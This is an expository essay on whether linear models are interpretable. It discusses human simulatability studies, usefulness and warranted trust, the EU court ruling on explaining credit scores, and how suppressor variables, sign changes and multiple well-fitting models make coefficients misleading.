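*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) includes a study in which 25 people answered questions about how the hour of the day affects a model's prediction of bike rentals. They were right 54% of the time when the model had separate curves for different conditions, such as working days and days off, and 34% of the time with an additive model that used heatmaps for pairs of features. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert scored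 65% with the separate curves and 31% with the heatmaps. The researchers did not vary the order of the two formats, so practice may account for some of the difference. People gave many wrong answers even with the separate curves, although reading a curve takes very little arithmetic.

A much larger experiment shows that predicting an algorithm's output is different from computing it. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked them to predict which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants were right about 80% of the time or more when the algorithm ranked posts by a large language model's rating of their writing quality, but did little better than guessing when it used the share of commas in a post's punctuation.

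Counting commas is far easier than running a language model, but nobody told participants the rule, and few people think of commas. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people can predict an algorithm if it follows a single familiar concept and applies it as they would. Participants who had worked out the exact rule were right 97.5% of the time, so applying a rule was rarely the problem. The experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt that linear models are simple when people can see the formula.

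However, it complicates using prediction to test simulatability. No participant could have stepped through the language model's calculations, so the model fails Lipton's test even if people predict its outputs well. Some participants even predicted well using a false theory. One ranked shorter posts higher and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also measures understanding by asking people to predict outputs, but treats prediction as only one component of understanding.

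### What a threshold would have to specify

Lipton's test covers only time, but people also make mistakes, and larger models give them more chances to. Suppose someone gets 99% of steps right. With five features there are ten steps, and the chance of a flawless calculation is 90%. With 50 features it is 37%, and with 1,000, which could take most of a working day, it is practically zero. Many mistakes would be too small to matter, but a missed minus sign could reverse the decision.

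None of these experiments shows how many features a linear model can have before it stops being simulatable. They do suggest that a usable threshold would have to state who does the calculation, with what tools, in how much time and with what success rate. A hospital could require, for instance, that nine out of ten nurses get the score right within two minutes on paper. Slack's online participants fell well short of a nine-in-ten success rate, even with five features or fewer and a calculator available. They might have done better with a different format, since their worksheets used coefficients such as −0.09 and −0.26, which are much harder to multiply by than whole numbers.

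It is also unclear how far results from paid volunteers apply to professionals. Lage and colleagues note that they designed their tasks for expert users and that more than half of their recruits could not do them. A fixed fee also gives people a reason to hurry. Because the features were letters or alien symptoms, participants could not notice that a total was absurd, as a nurse might with a familiar score. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how well professionals can compute a model they know.

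The JPMorgan survey and the heatmaps show that expertise doesn't remove every difficulty. But those experts were also seeing the models for the first time, whereas a triage nurse may add up the same score several times a shift. Studies of practised users would be more informative, but human studies are hard to scale, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to replace participants with language models.

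## What do usefulness and justified trust require?

Even if every nurse on a ward can compute the disease score without a mistake, the hospital still has to decide whether the nurses should act on it. The usefulness definition is relevant to that decision, unlike the experiments with worksheets and alien diets. It is harder to state precisely than the computational definition, partly because Rudin, its main source, doesn't believe that one wording can fit every field.

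### Useful to whom, and for what

Rudin concludes that interpretability can't have an all-purpose definition because it is specific to a domain. Usually, Rudin writes, designers limit a model's form so that it is "either useful to someone, or obeys structural knowledge of the ...". Structural knowledge includes physical laws, known causes and monotonicity constraints, which stop the output from ever falling (or ever rising) as a feature increases. For example, a lender might require that one more missed payment never lowers an applicant's predicted risk.

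This description doesn't require anyone to compute the output. Rudin favours small models for many kinds of tabular data, citing the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven things at once, but adds that sparsity is useful in some domains and not in others. Rudin also describes a spectrum that runs from models where people understand how all the features act together to models with only a light restriction, such as a single monotonicity constraint. A large neural network with that constraint would fail the computational definition, but the lender would know for certain that increasing the constrained feature, with the others held fixed, never moves the output in the wrong direction.

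Rudin and colleagues later changed the wording. In their version, an interpretable model obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They describe training as a search for the model that minimises

average error + C × interpretability penalty

among the models that satisfy the constraints. The number C sets how much extra error the designers will accept for a more interpretable model. With medical records, the penalty might be the number of features. With photographs that would be pointless, because a classifier that looks at only a few pixels is no easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues compare this with accuracy, which researchers also measure in many ways without expecting one measure to suit every problem. Designers may have to revise their choice several times with domain experts.

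A definition this flexible could exclude nothing. Even an opaque spam filter is useful to everyone with an inbox. The definition excludes anything only if the usefulness must come from what people learn by examining the model, and not just from its outputs. For example, in Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The significant improvements came when the team interpreted the results, found errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and reprocessed the data.

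People can also learn from what a model leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. If they could see the formula, they would notice the omission and could allow for it. A doctor who reads the disease score can see that smoking isn't in it. Readers can spot such omissions without doing any arithmetic, as long as they understand the labels.

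A model's usefulness also depends on the decision it supports. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) points out that even transparent models show only how they use correlations, while many decisions depend on causes. Suppose a linear model predicts a shop's sales from its advertising budget and its number of visitors, and advertising works only by bringing in visitors. The coefficient for advertising may then be close to zero, because it describes how predicted sales change when the budget grows but the number of visitors stays the same. The model could forecast next month's sales very well and still mislead a manager setting the budget. Zapata Gonzalez proposes drawing a graph of the causes and fitting a small, readable model to each link, so that a change in advertising affects sales through the number of visitors.

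### Fitting a linear model to its audience

*Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) treats interpretability as covering both how easy a model is to understand in a domain and how likely people there are to use it. Ustun and Rudin note that a model can be highly interpretable to one audience and completely uninterpretable to another, so practitioners have to tailor it to their audience.

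For a linear model, tailoring mostly means adjusting the number of features, the size of the coefficients and their signs. Fewer features make the model easier to take in, although experts may find a very short one simplistic. Small whole-number coefficients make the features' influence easier to compare. The signs matter because correlations between features often produce coefficients that contradict what experts believe.

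Ustun and Rudin's method lets practitioners set these properties directly. In its simplest form, a program searches for the coefficients that minimise

share of cases misclassified + C × number of features used

With 1,000 patients and C = 0.005, an extra feature has to correct more than five patients' classifications to be included. The hospital can also limit every coefficient to whole numbers between −10 and 10, and forbid negative coefficients for features that doctors believe raise the risk. If doctors believe age raises the risk, the program has to give age a positive coefficient or leave it out, so it can't produce the disease score, which gives age a coefficient of −0.5.

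Such a constraint makes the model easier to accept, but improves it only if the doctors are right. If they are wrong, it hides evidence that could have corrected them. Ustun and Rudin quote Stefan Rüping's warning that people tend to find a fact understandable if they already know it. Rüping's counterexample is the statement that rhinoceroses can fly, which is very easy to understand but which nobody believes. Likelihood of use is therefore a doubtful part of any definition meant to secure justified trust, since people may use a model because it confirms their opinions.

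### Measuring usefulness with people

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability on the principle "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which would apply to the disease score as follows.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Doctors | Diagnose patients with and without the formula |
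| Human-grounded | Volunteers | Compute the score, or say what would change it |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A researcher counts the features |

Slack and colleagues' worksheets belong to the middle level, and Billa and colleagues' use of sparsity as a stand-in belongs to the lowest. Doshi-Velez and Kim don't object to counting features once experiments with people have shown that fewer features help. But only the top level tests usefulness directly. At that level, they would ask whether people catch more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less, and compare the model's explanations with those that one person gives another.

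Application-grounded studies take up a lot of experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that results would carry over between tasks with similar constraints, such as the time available. A nurse at a bedside has to understand a model quickly, while a scientist can spend days on it. A linear model with 40 features might therefore be useful to the scientist but not to the nurse, even if both can compute its output.

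### Do people perform better after learning from the model?

Donald Michie proposed a stricter test in 1988, with three criteria that *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches this to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone. A linear model arguably meets the strong criterion because it can be written as a formula, but it meets the ultra-strong one only if the formula helps its readers perform better in this way.

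Muggleton and colleagues ran the first documented test of this kind. They disguised the concept of a grandparent as a problem in an invented branch of chemistry so that participants wouldn't recognise it. A program called Metagol learned the rule from examples. Participants could not work out the rule from the examples themselves, but they applied it correctly to new cases after seeing the program's version.

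A preliminary experiment with 78 cognitive science students suggests that being able to name a rule helps people use it. The students read short logic programs that defined family relationships without naming them, then answered seven questions about each. Those who recognised the program for "grandparent" got 6.6 answers right on average, against 5.0 for those who gave it a wrong name. For "ancestor", a harder concept, the averages were 5.8 and 3.1. This doesn't prove that naming the rule helped, because some students may have been better at both tasks. But the result fits Lipton's requirement that the parts of a model have an intuitive meaning.

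Later studies express the benefit of a model as a difference between two randomly chosen groups:

benefit = average score after studying the model's explanation − average score after studying examples only

Explanations can make people perform worse, as Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. They taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, using explanations based on rules that a program had learned. People did significantly better than self-taught players when the rules were short and easy to carry out, but significantly worse than with no explanation when the rules were too complex or took too many mental steps. One shortcut that helped was counting their pairs (two marks in a line with the third square free) instead of thinking through future moves.

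Michie's criterion therefore includes part of the computational definition, because participants have to apply the rule from memory. A linear model with 1,000 features would almost certainly fail, however accurate it was. But the criterion also depends on whether the coefficients are right. If age had the wrong sign in the disease score, people who learned the formula could judge patients worse than before.

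Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, applied the criterion to explanations written by language models. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit, where the best test comes closest to halving the number of suspects. With eight suspects, a test that splits them evenly always leaves four, while one that splits them one and seven usually leaves seven. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated this kind of explanation above the handwritten templates from earlier studies. But people who read the explanations did no better than people who taught themselves. Short explanations by human experts helped only learners who had started out better. The study was exploratory and used language models from early 2025, so newer ones may teach better, but it still shows that a high rating for an explanation is poor evidence of its usefulness.

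Researchers still recommend the criterion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes it as a central objective for AI systems that do research, arguing that it makes explanations testable. However, all these experiments used logical rules. Muggleton and colleagues remark that people who call regression and additive models interpretable are referring almost exclusively to a mathematical property.

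The same test would be easy to run on a linear model. One group of trainee doctors could study 200 patient records while another studied the disease score, and both could then assess new patients without notes. If the second group did better, they would have learned something from the formula. But they might only be applying it in their heads without understanding the disease any better, and experienced doctors might gain nothing from it because they already know what is in it. The criterion measures what a particular audience learns, which is close to usefulness, but it doesn't measure whether they know when to rely on the model.

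### Feeling trust, relying on a model and having good grounds

A doctor feels trust in the disease score when she is comfortable with it, and relies on it when she acts on it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes a physician as relying on a medical AI "by accepting the predictions" after delegating the task to it. A nurse may rely on a score without feeling any trust in it, because hospital rules require its use. Justified trust requires more than feeling trust or relying on the score, because the user must have good grounds for relying on it and must stop where the model fails.

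Lipton asked what researchers mean when they say that people need interpretability to trust a model. If trust is confidence that the model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it, and interpretability serves no purpose. If trust is the ease people feel with a model they understand, that understanding may have no practical value.

Lipton also considers two meanings of trust that make interpretability more useful. One is confidence that the model will serve our real goals under real conditions, which can differ from those in training. For example, a model that forecasts crime for police may predict well without accounting for racial bias in its training data.

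The other is willingness to hand over control, which depends on both how many cases the model gets wrong and which ones. Suppose doctors and a model each misjudge 10 patients in 100. If they misjudge the same ten, letting the model decide adds no errors. If they misjudge different patients, the model alone will get ten wrong whom the doctors would have judged correctly, so it is worth keeping the doctors involved.

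Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make the idea of good grounds more exact. In their account, people can trust a model only if they have something to lose, and they always trust it to do something specific, such as to be correct or not to discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy in that respect if it is capable of doing the thing. Trust is "warranted" if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would reduce the trust. This is the nearest match to justified trust as the usefulness definition needs it. (Jacovi and colleagues avoid the word "justified" because sociologists use it for trust that nobody betrayed, which can be a matter of luck.)

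They also argue that trusting a model to be correct is different from believing in its overall accuracy. Suppose a credit model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the bank has equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. But once loan officers know the pattern, they can rely on the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others, even though the model hasn't improved.

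Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its record. Jacovi and colleagues compare the two with trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies and trusting one with a long history of correct diagnoses. To trust a model for its reasoning, a person has to understand how it actually reaches its output and find that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. A cardiologist can compare the disease score with what cardiologists know about blood pressure, but a patient who can do the same sum without knowing how age should affect the disease has nothing to compare it with. Jacovi and colleagues argue that laypeople can't gain this kind of trust in even a simple decision tree if the task requires expert knowledge. The same applies to linear models, which is a strong argument against treating computability as sufficient for trust.

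The cardiologist may also conclude from such a comparison that the formula is wrong and stop using it. Rudin and colleagues would count that as interpretability working properly, and Jacovi and colleagues agree that distrust is desirable when the model is untrustworthy.

### Can a good record replace a readable model?

If an opaque model has been right for 9,900 of the last 10,000 patients, a hospital has good reason to use it even though nobody can explain its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this reasoning for postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. People trust these systems without an explanation because they have studied the problems thoroughly and tested the systems well in real use.

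This is a sound objection to the claim that justified trust requires interpretability, because a good record can be enough to justify trust. It also exposes a gap in the usefulness definition. If supporting justified trust were enough to make a model interpretable, an opaque model with an excellent record would wrongly count as interpretable. The definition must also require that users can judge the model by examining its reasoning. Under that definition, the opaque model is trustworthy but not interpretable.

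Defenders of interpretability can reply that a model's track record is often weaker evidence than it seems. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust in a track record as essentially trust in the evaluation behind it. The evaluation cases have to resemble future cases, so a bank that has tested its model only while house prices were rising knows little about how the model will perform when they fall.

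A model's reported performance can also mislead. Rudin and colleagues mention a model for fertility treatment whose reported performance was too high because the test included many obvious cases. Suppose a test has 80 obvious cases, all of which the model gets right, and 20 difficult ones, of which it gets 12 right. Its accuracy is 92% overall but only 60% on the difficult cases, where doctors want help. Rudin and colleagues argue that if we can't trust reported performance, interpretability becomes crucial for deciding whether to trust the model.

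Doshi-Velez and Kim give a further reason, which they call incompleteness. The designers may have left something important out of the goal, and testing against that goal won't reveal the omission. Their example is a clinical system designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. It could pass every test of cholesterol control and still recommend drugs that people stop taking. A doctor who could see how the system selects drugs might notice that it never takes side effects into account.

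It isn't clear how far reliability removes the need for interpretability. Rudin and colleagues agree that some models needn't be interpretable, such as those used for low-stakes decisions like advertising, or those whose output a person can check and correct afterwards. But they want even very reliable self-driving cars to be interpretable, because someone will need to find out why a car crashed. The same argument seems to apply to the aircraft systems that Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt.

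Reading a model also cannot replace checking its record of predictions. The disease score is fully readable, but nobody should use it, because it is invented and has no record. Examining a formula is a good way to find reasons for suspicion, such as a missing feature or an odd sign, but a much weaker way to establish that the formula predicts well. A hospital choosing between two models with equally good records should usually prefer the readable one. If the readable model has never been tested on patients, the hospital should give the other model's record more weight than readability.

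### When a good presentation creates the trust

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model with a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so the interface is a rough sign of the model's quality. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface will trust it just as much after the model gets worse. Such trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

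A formula can have the same effect. Three whole-number coefficients with the expected signs look like established medical knowledge, even if no one has checked them against patients. This is a problem for any version of the usefulness definition that relies only on what users say. If a model were interpretable whenever people said that it helped them and that they trusted it, persuading them to say so would make any model interpretable.

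We should test trust instead of asking people about it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring how much people trust a model, changing how well it works, and measuring again. Suppose doctors reviewing old cases follow the disease score for 80% of patients, and researchers then swap in a version they know is worse. A drop to 30% would show that the doctors' trust depended on the model's quality, while no change would show that it didn't. The doctors must also have something at stake and need the model's help. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task tells us nothing, and they considered methods for evaluating warranted trust underdeveloped.

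They also caution against relying on simulatability alone. People who predict a model's output correctly may have found a pattern that won't hold elsewhere, and they may trust the model for reasons unrelated to its quality.

This reply saves the definition, but it means nobody can tell whether a model is interpretable from its formula alone, since that depends on who uses the model, for what, and how they respond when it fails. The claim that linear models are interpretable is then incomplete, much like the claim that a textbook is helpful. A researcher would have to name the users and the task before anyone could test it.

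### The EU ruling on explaining a credit score

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that phrase means.

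Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer, whom the judgment calls CK, that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. Equal weights are about the simplest coefficients a linear model can have, but CK couldn't have computed anything from them without knowing which values the company had assigned to her data. An Austrian court found the explanation insufficient. There were also signs that it was false, because the information CK received showed that she had very good credit standing.

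An expert appointed by a Vienna court said the company should disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. This comes close to the computational definition, since CK could then have worked out her own score. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had told the truth.

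The Court of Justice instead reasoned that the main purpose of the right to this information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. They are therefore entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. A company also can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its calculations are complicated.

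According to the judgment, the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the company used the data. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different data. If the real assessment differed from the equally weighted one, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference. A company that invokes trade secrets has to show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The Court left the outcome of CK's own case to the Austrian judges.

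The Court objected to companies handing over complex formulas without further explanation, but it left open whether a short scoring system with plain labels would be enough. Linear models also make it easy to provide the information that the Court suggested. Under the invented lending rule, someone with a steady job, a long credit history and an earlier default has 5 + 2 − 3 = 4 points and needs 5. The bank could tell this applicant that they would have been approved if they had owned a home or had no earlier default.

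The Court's standard is closer to the usefulness definition because it depends on what the person can do with the information. CK has to be able to understand and challenge the decision. But the standard covers only part of that definition, because the passage on explanations doesn't require Dun & Bradstreet to show that its factors predict who will pay their phone bill.

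## Can a model be easy to compute and still mislead about its domain?

The Court of Justice wanted people to understand how their data affects a decision. Someone can understand that perfectly and still draw false conclusions about the world. A doctor who sees that the disease score subtracts half a point for every year of age may infer that older patients are less likely to have the disease. That inference can be false even if the score is right about every patient.

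The doctor's mistake is common because people often treat a linear model's coefficients as the effects of its features. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) rejects the idea that linear models are always interpretable, and traces that idea to a narrow definition of interpretability as "computational simplicity". In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe how the mistake can arise with blood pressure, age and a disease.

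### Why the disease score subtracts points for age

Suppose that a patient's blood pressure is the sum of a normal reading for their age and a contribution from the disease:

blood pressure = 100 + 0.5 × age + s

Here s is the disease signal. It is independent of age, so 80-year-olds have the same range of values as 30-year-olds. Solving for s gives

s = blood pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age

which is the disease score. The score therefore recovers the disease signal exactly. A normal reading for a 60-year-old is 130, so a reading of 150 is 20 points too high. For an 80-year-old, 140 is normal, and the same reading is only 10 points too high.

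Age carries no information about the disease in this example, so a linear model that predicts s from age alone would give it a coefficient of zero. Age has a coefficient of −0.5 in the disease score only because subtracting 0.5 × age removes the part of blood pressure that comes from ageing. This makes age a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. The idea dates from the 1940s, and its published definitions partly contradict one another, as Martin and Haufe note in *cc-Shapley* (2026).

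We can calculate how much the score owes to age. Let age have a standard deviation of 20 years and s one of 10 points. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent parts add up, so

variance of blood pressure = 0.5² × 20² + 10² = 100 + 100 = 200

Half of the variation in blood pressure comes from age and half from the disease. Suppose an expert deletes age from the model because it has nothing to do with the disease. With only blood pressure left, ordinary least squares sets the coefficient to the covariance of blood pressure with the outcome (how far the two rise and fall together) divided by the variance of blood pressure. Blood pressure varies with s only through its s term, so the covariance is the variance of s, which is 100.

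coefficient of blood pressure = 100 / 200 = 0.5

explained variance = 100² / (200 × 100) = 50%

Deleting age therefore halves the coefficient of blood pressure and cuts the explained variance from 100% to 50%, so the expert made the model much worse despite being right about the disease. If the average patient is 50 years old with a reading of 130, as before, the new formula is 0.5 × blood pressure − 60. It gives both the 60-year-old and the 80-year-old a score of 15, but their correct scores are 20 and 10.

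### Covariances instead of coefficients

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe this problem in brain research in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Linear models are trained to work out from many sensors what a person is doing or imagining, and it was common to read the coefficients as a map of the brain areas involved. But a sensor that picks up only the heartbeat can get a large coefficient, because the model can use it to subtract the heartbeat from another sensor's signal. In one of the paper's examples, the uninformative sensor has twice the weight of the informative one. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place.

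They distinguish backward models, which compute the outcome from the measurements, from forward models, which describe how the outcome produces the measurements. The disease score is a backward model, and the equation for blood pressure is a forward one. For a linear model, they propose reporting each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of the coefficients.

Someone who has the patients' records can calculate these covariances without knowing the equation for blood pressure. The records would show that blood pressure has a variance of 200, age has a variance of 400, and the covariance between the two is 200. The covariances with the score are then

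blood pressure: 1 × 200 − 0.5 × 200 = 100

age: 1 × 200 − 0.5 × 400 = 0

Dividing both by the variance of the score, which is also 100, gives 1 and 0. So, on average, patients who score one point higher have blood pressure one point higher and are the same age.

Other common measures don't reveal that age is unrelated to the disease:

| Measure | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −0.5 |
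| Coefficient × standard deviation | 14.1 | −10 |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling | 400 | 200 |
| Covariance with the score | 100 | 0 |

Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation puts features with different units on a common scale, and it makes age look about 70% as important as blood pressure. Shuffling the patients' ages makes the formula less accurate than giving everybody the average score. Both measures correctly show how much the formula relies on age, but they don't show whether age is related to the disease.

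We can also use the covariances to detect a bad model. If we flip the sign of the age term, as in the formula that gave the 60-year-old a score of 80, the covariance between age and the output becomes 400. The flipped score rises steeply with age although the disease doesn't. A hospital could find this out by comparing the scores with patients' diagnoses.

Covariances can't replace the coefficients, because a reader who saw only the zero covariance for age might delete age from the model. They are also only as reliable as the model, and Haufe and colleagues advise checking its accuracy before interpreting them. Brain researchers now routinely use the method. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to a linear model of people's choices, but interprets only the size of the results because arbitrary decisions in the analysis can affect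 their sign.

Another option is to change the features. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compares ways of removing the correlation between features before training. In its two-feature example, only partial regression removed the suppressor's weight. This method subtracts from one feature the part that another can predict. In the disease example, this means replacing blood pressure with "points above normal for the patient's age". The new feature gets a coefficient of 1 and age gets zero. The predictions stay the same, but the formula no longer leads to the doctor's mistake. But the analyst has to know which feature to adjust, because adjusting age for blood pressure instead leaves coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5.

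### The same problem in explanation methods

Post-hoc explanations may not solve this problem. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested several explanation methods, including LIME and an approximation of Shapley values. They trained linear classifiers on images they had generated, so they knew which pixels were related to the right answer. Most of the methods failed to distinguish those pixels from the suppressors.

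Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the reason for a model with two features. If the first feature contains the signal plus noise, and the second contains only something correlated with that noise, the best linear model has

coefficient of suppressor / coefficient of informative feature = −c × (s₁ / s₂)

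where c is the correlation between the noise and the suppressor, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. In the disease example, the noise is 0.5 × age. Its correlation with age is 1 and its standard deviation is 10, so the ratio is −1 × 10 / 20 = −0.5, as it should be. If age accounted for little of the noise, with a correlation of 0.2, the ratio would be only −0.1. Suppressors therefore don't always get large coefficients, but nothing in the formula limits how large they can be. Many explanation methods build on the coefficients and so give the suppressor some importance too. For example, the Shapley values for the 60-year-old included a loss of 5 points for age.

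*Explainable AI needs formalization* turns these results into a general requirement that any feature a method marks as important should have a statistical association with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues argue that simple models have the same problem, because nobody can interpret their coefficients unambiguously without knowing how the data arose.

In a second invented population, blood pressure is unrelated to age, the disease is less common in older people, and the same formula predicts it perfectly. If the variances are the same as before, the covariance of age with the score is now −200 instead of zero, so subtracting points for age reflects a real difference between old and young patients. The formula and every calculation with it are identical in the two populations, so a doctor who has only the formula can't tell which population her patients come from.

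Haufe and colleagues point out that this matters for discrimination, because a model may include a protected attribute only to cancel out its influence. Suppose a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old both have a disease signal of 5. Their blood pressure readings are 125 and 145, and the disease score correctly gives both patients 5. If a rule forbids the use of age, the hospital has to use 0.5 × blood pressure − 60, which gives the younger patient 2.5 and the older one 12.5, so their scores now differ because of their ages.

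*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) tries to extend the covariance remedy beyond linear models. Its method starts with a linear approximation for one case, such as LIME produces, and converts the coefficients into covariances using training data that resembles the case. In a small test with one suppressor among three features, LIME and two other methods gave the suppressor substantial importance, while the new method gave it almost none. The new method also produced fewer false positives on artificial images and on brain scans with artificial lesions. Such tests need artificial data because the right answer for real scans is usually unknown, so it's less clear how much the method would help a radiologist.

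### Are the coefficients wrong?

A defender of linear models can reply that the coefficients are correct. The disease score does subtract half a point per year, as anyone who computes it can confirm. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) doubts that linear models deserve to be called intrinsically interpretable, but accepts that the coefficients describe such a model fully and faithfully. On this view, only the doctor's claim about patients is false, and that claim is not part of the formula.

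The reply is sound, and the coefficient is also correct about the patients, as long as we read it as a comparison between people with the same blood pressure. Among patients with a reading of 150, those aged 80 have a weaker disease signal than those aged 60. The mistake is to drop the condition and conclude that older patients in general have less of the disease, or that ageing protects them.

The condition is easy to forget, and sometimes the correct reading is of little use. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. They assume that

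glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + random noise

where carbohydrates are in grams, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients are diabetic. A glucose reading of 125 means a chance of diabetes above 99% if the patient ate nothing, but only about 3% after 60 grams of carbohydrates, because the breakfast accounts for most of the excess. A large breakfast therefore counts as evidence against diabetes once we know the glucose reading. Nobody should conclude that a large breakfast prevents it.

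We avoid that conclusion because we know that breakfast affects glucose but not diabetes. Martin and Haufe argue that such causal knowledge is necessary and can't in general come from the data alone. They propose a version of Shapley values that uses a diagram of causes and assigns breakfast no importance. Their method depends on the diagram being accurate, so it helps least with a disease whose causes nobody understands yet.

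Haufe and colleagues rightly complain that people who call simple models interpretable rarely state which conclusions the models support. "The score falls by half a point per year" follows from the formula alone, while "older patients are healthier" needs evidence about patients. Conclusions about treatment need evidence about causes. In the example, the disease raises blood pressure, but high blood pressure doesn't cause the disease. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 20 points would therefore lower the score by 20 but leave the patient just as ill.

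### When a coefficient changes sign

Lipton's flu example suggests that we should not always look at features one at a time, even though the disease example might favor doing so. The association between flu vaccination and the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

To see how this can happen, suppose that 80% of 1,000 older people and 20% of 1,000 younger people are vaccinated, and that the vaccine lowers everyone's risk by 4 percentage points.

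| Group | Risk if unvaccinated | Risk if vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 6% | 2% |
| Older | 20% | 16% |
| Everyone | 8.8% | 13.2% |

In a linear model whose only feature is vaccination, the coefficient for vaccination is +4.4 points, because most vaccinated people are old. If we add a feature for being in the older group, the coefficient for vaccination becomes −4. Both models are easy to compute and describe the data correctly. But only the second helps someone decide whether to get vaccinated, and even its coefficient would be misleading if the model left out another reason why people at high risk get vaccinated.

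The covariance remedy can also mislead, as it does in the second model. Vaccination covaries positively with the predicted risk because vaccinated people have higher predicted risks on average, so a reader who replaced the coefficients with covariances would again associate the vaccine with more flu. The covariance gives the better answer for age in the disease score, but the coefficient does for the vaccine. Readers can't tell which to use from the numbers alone, which supports Martin and Haufe's view that causal knowledge is necessary.

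### Many good models for the same data

With suppressors and vaccination, the coefficients at least have definite values once we have chosen the features. In practice, very different coefficients can produce almost the same predictions. Suppose that a nurse measures each patient's blood pressure twice, and that the second reading differs from the first by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. These three models all have the same age term as before:

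| Model | Coefficient of first reading | Coefficient of second reading | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 99% |
| C | 2 | −1 | 99% |

The second reading appears irrelevant in model A, harmful in B and protective in C. In real data, where no model is perfect, a difference of one percentage point in explained variance could easily be due to chance. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity of well-fitting models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

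The guarantee of a single best set of coefficients is less useful when a slightly different sample, or a penalty on large coefficients, can produce very different numbers. In their brain-imaging paper, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors each and fitted logistic regressions to them. The coefficients' average correlation with the true pattern of the signal was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours few nonzero coefficients, and 0.76 with one that favours small coefficients. When they converted the coefficients into covariances, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three methods.

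Using fewer features didn't solve the problem. Even the models with few nonzero coefficients had large weights in a corner of the sensor grid where there was no signal, only noise that the models needed to cancel. These weights were so stable across the datasets that a significance test would have found them significant. Such a test can show that a coefficient isn't zero, but not that the feature has anything to do with the outcome.

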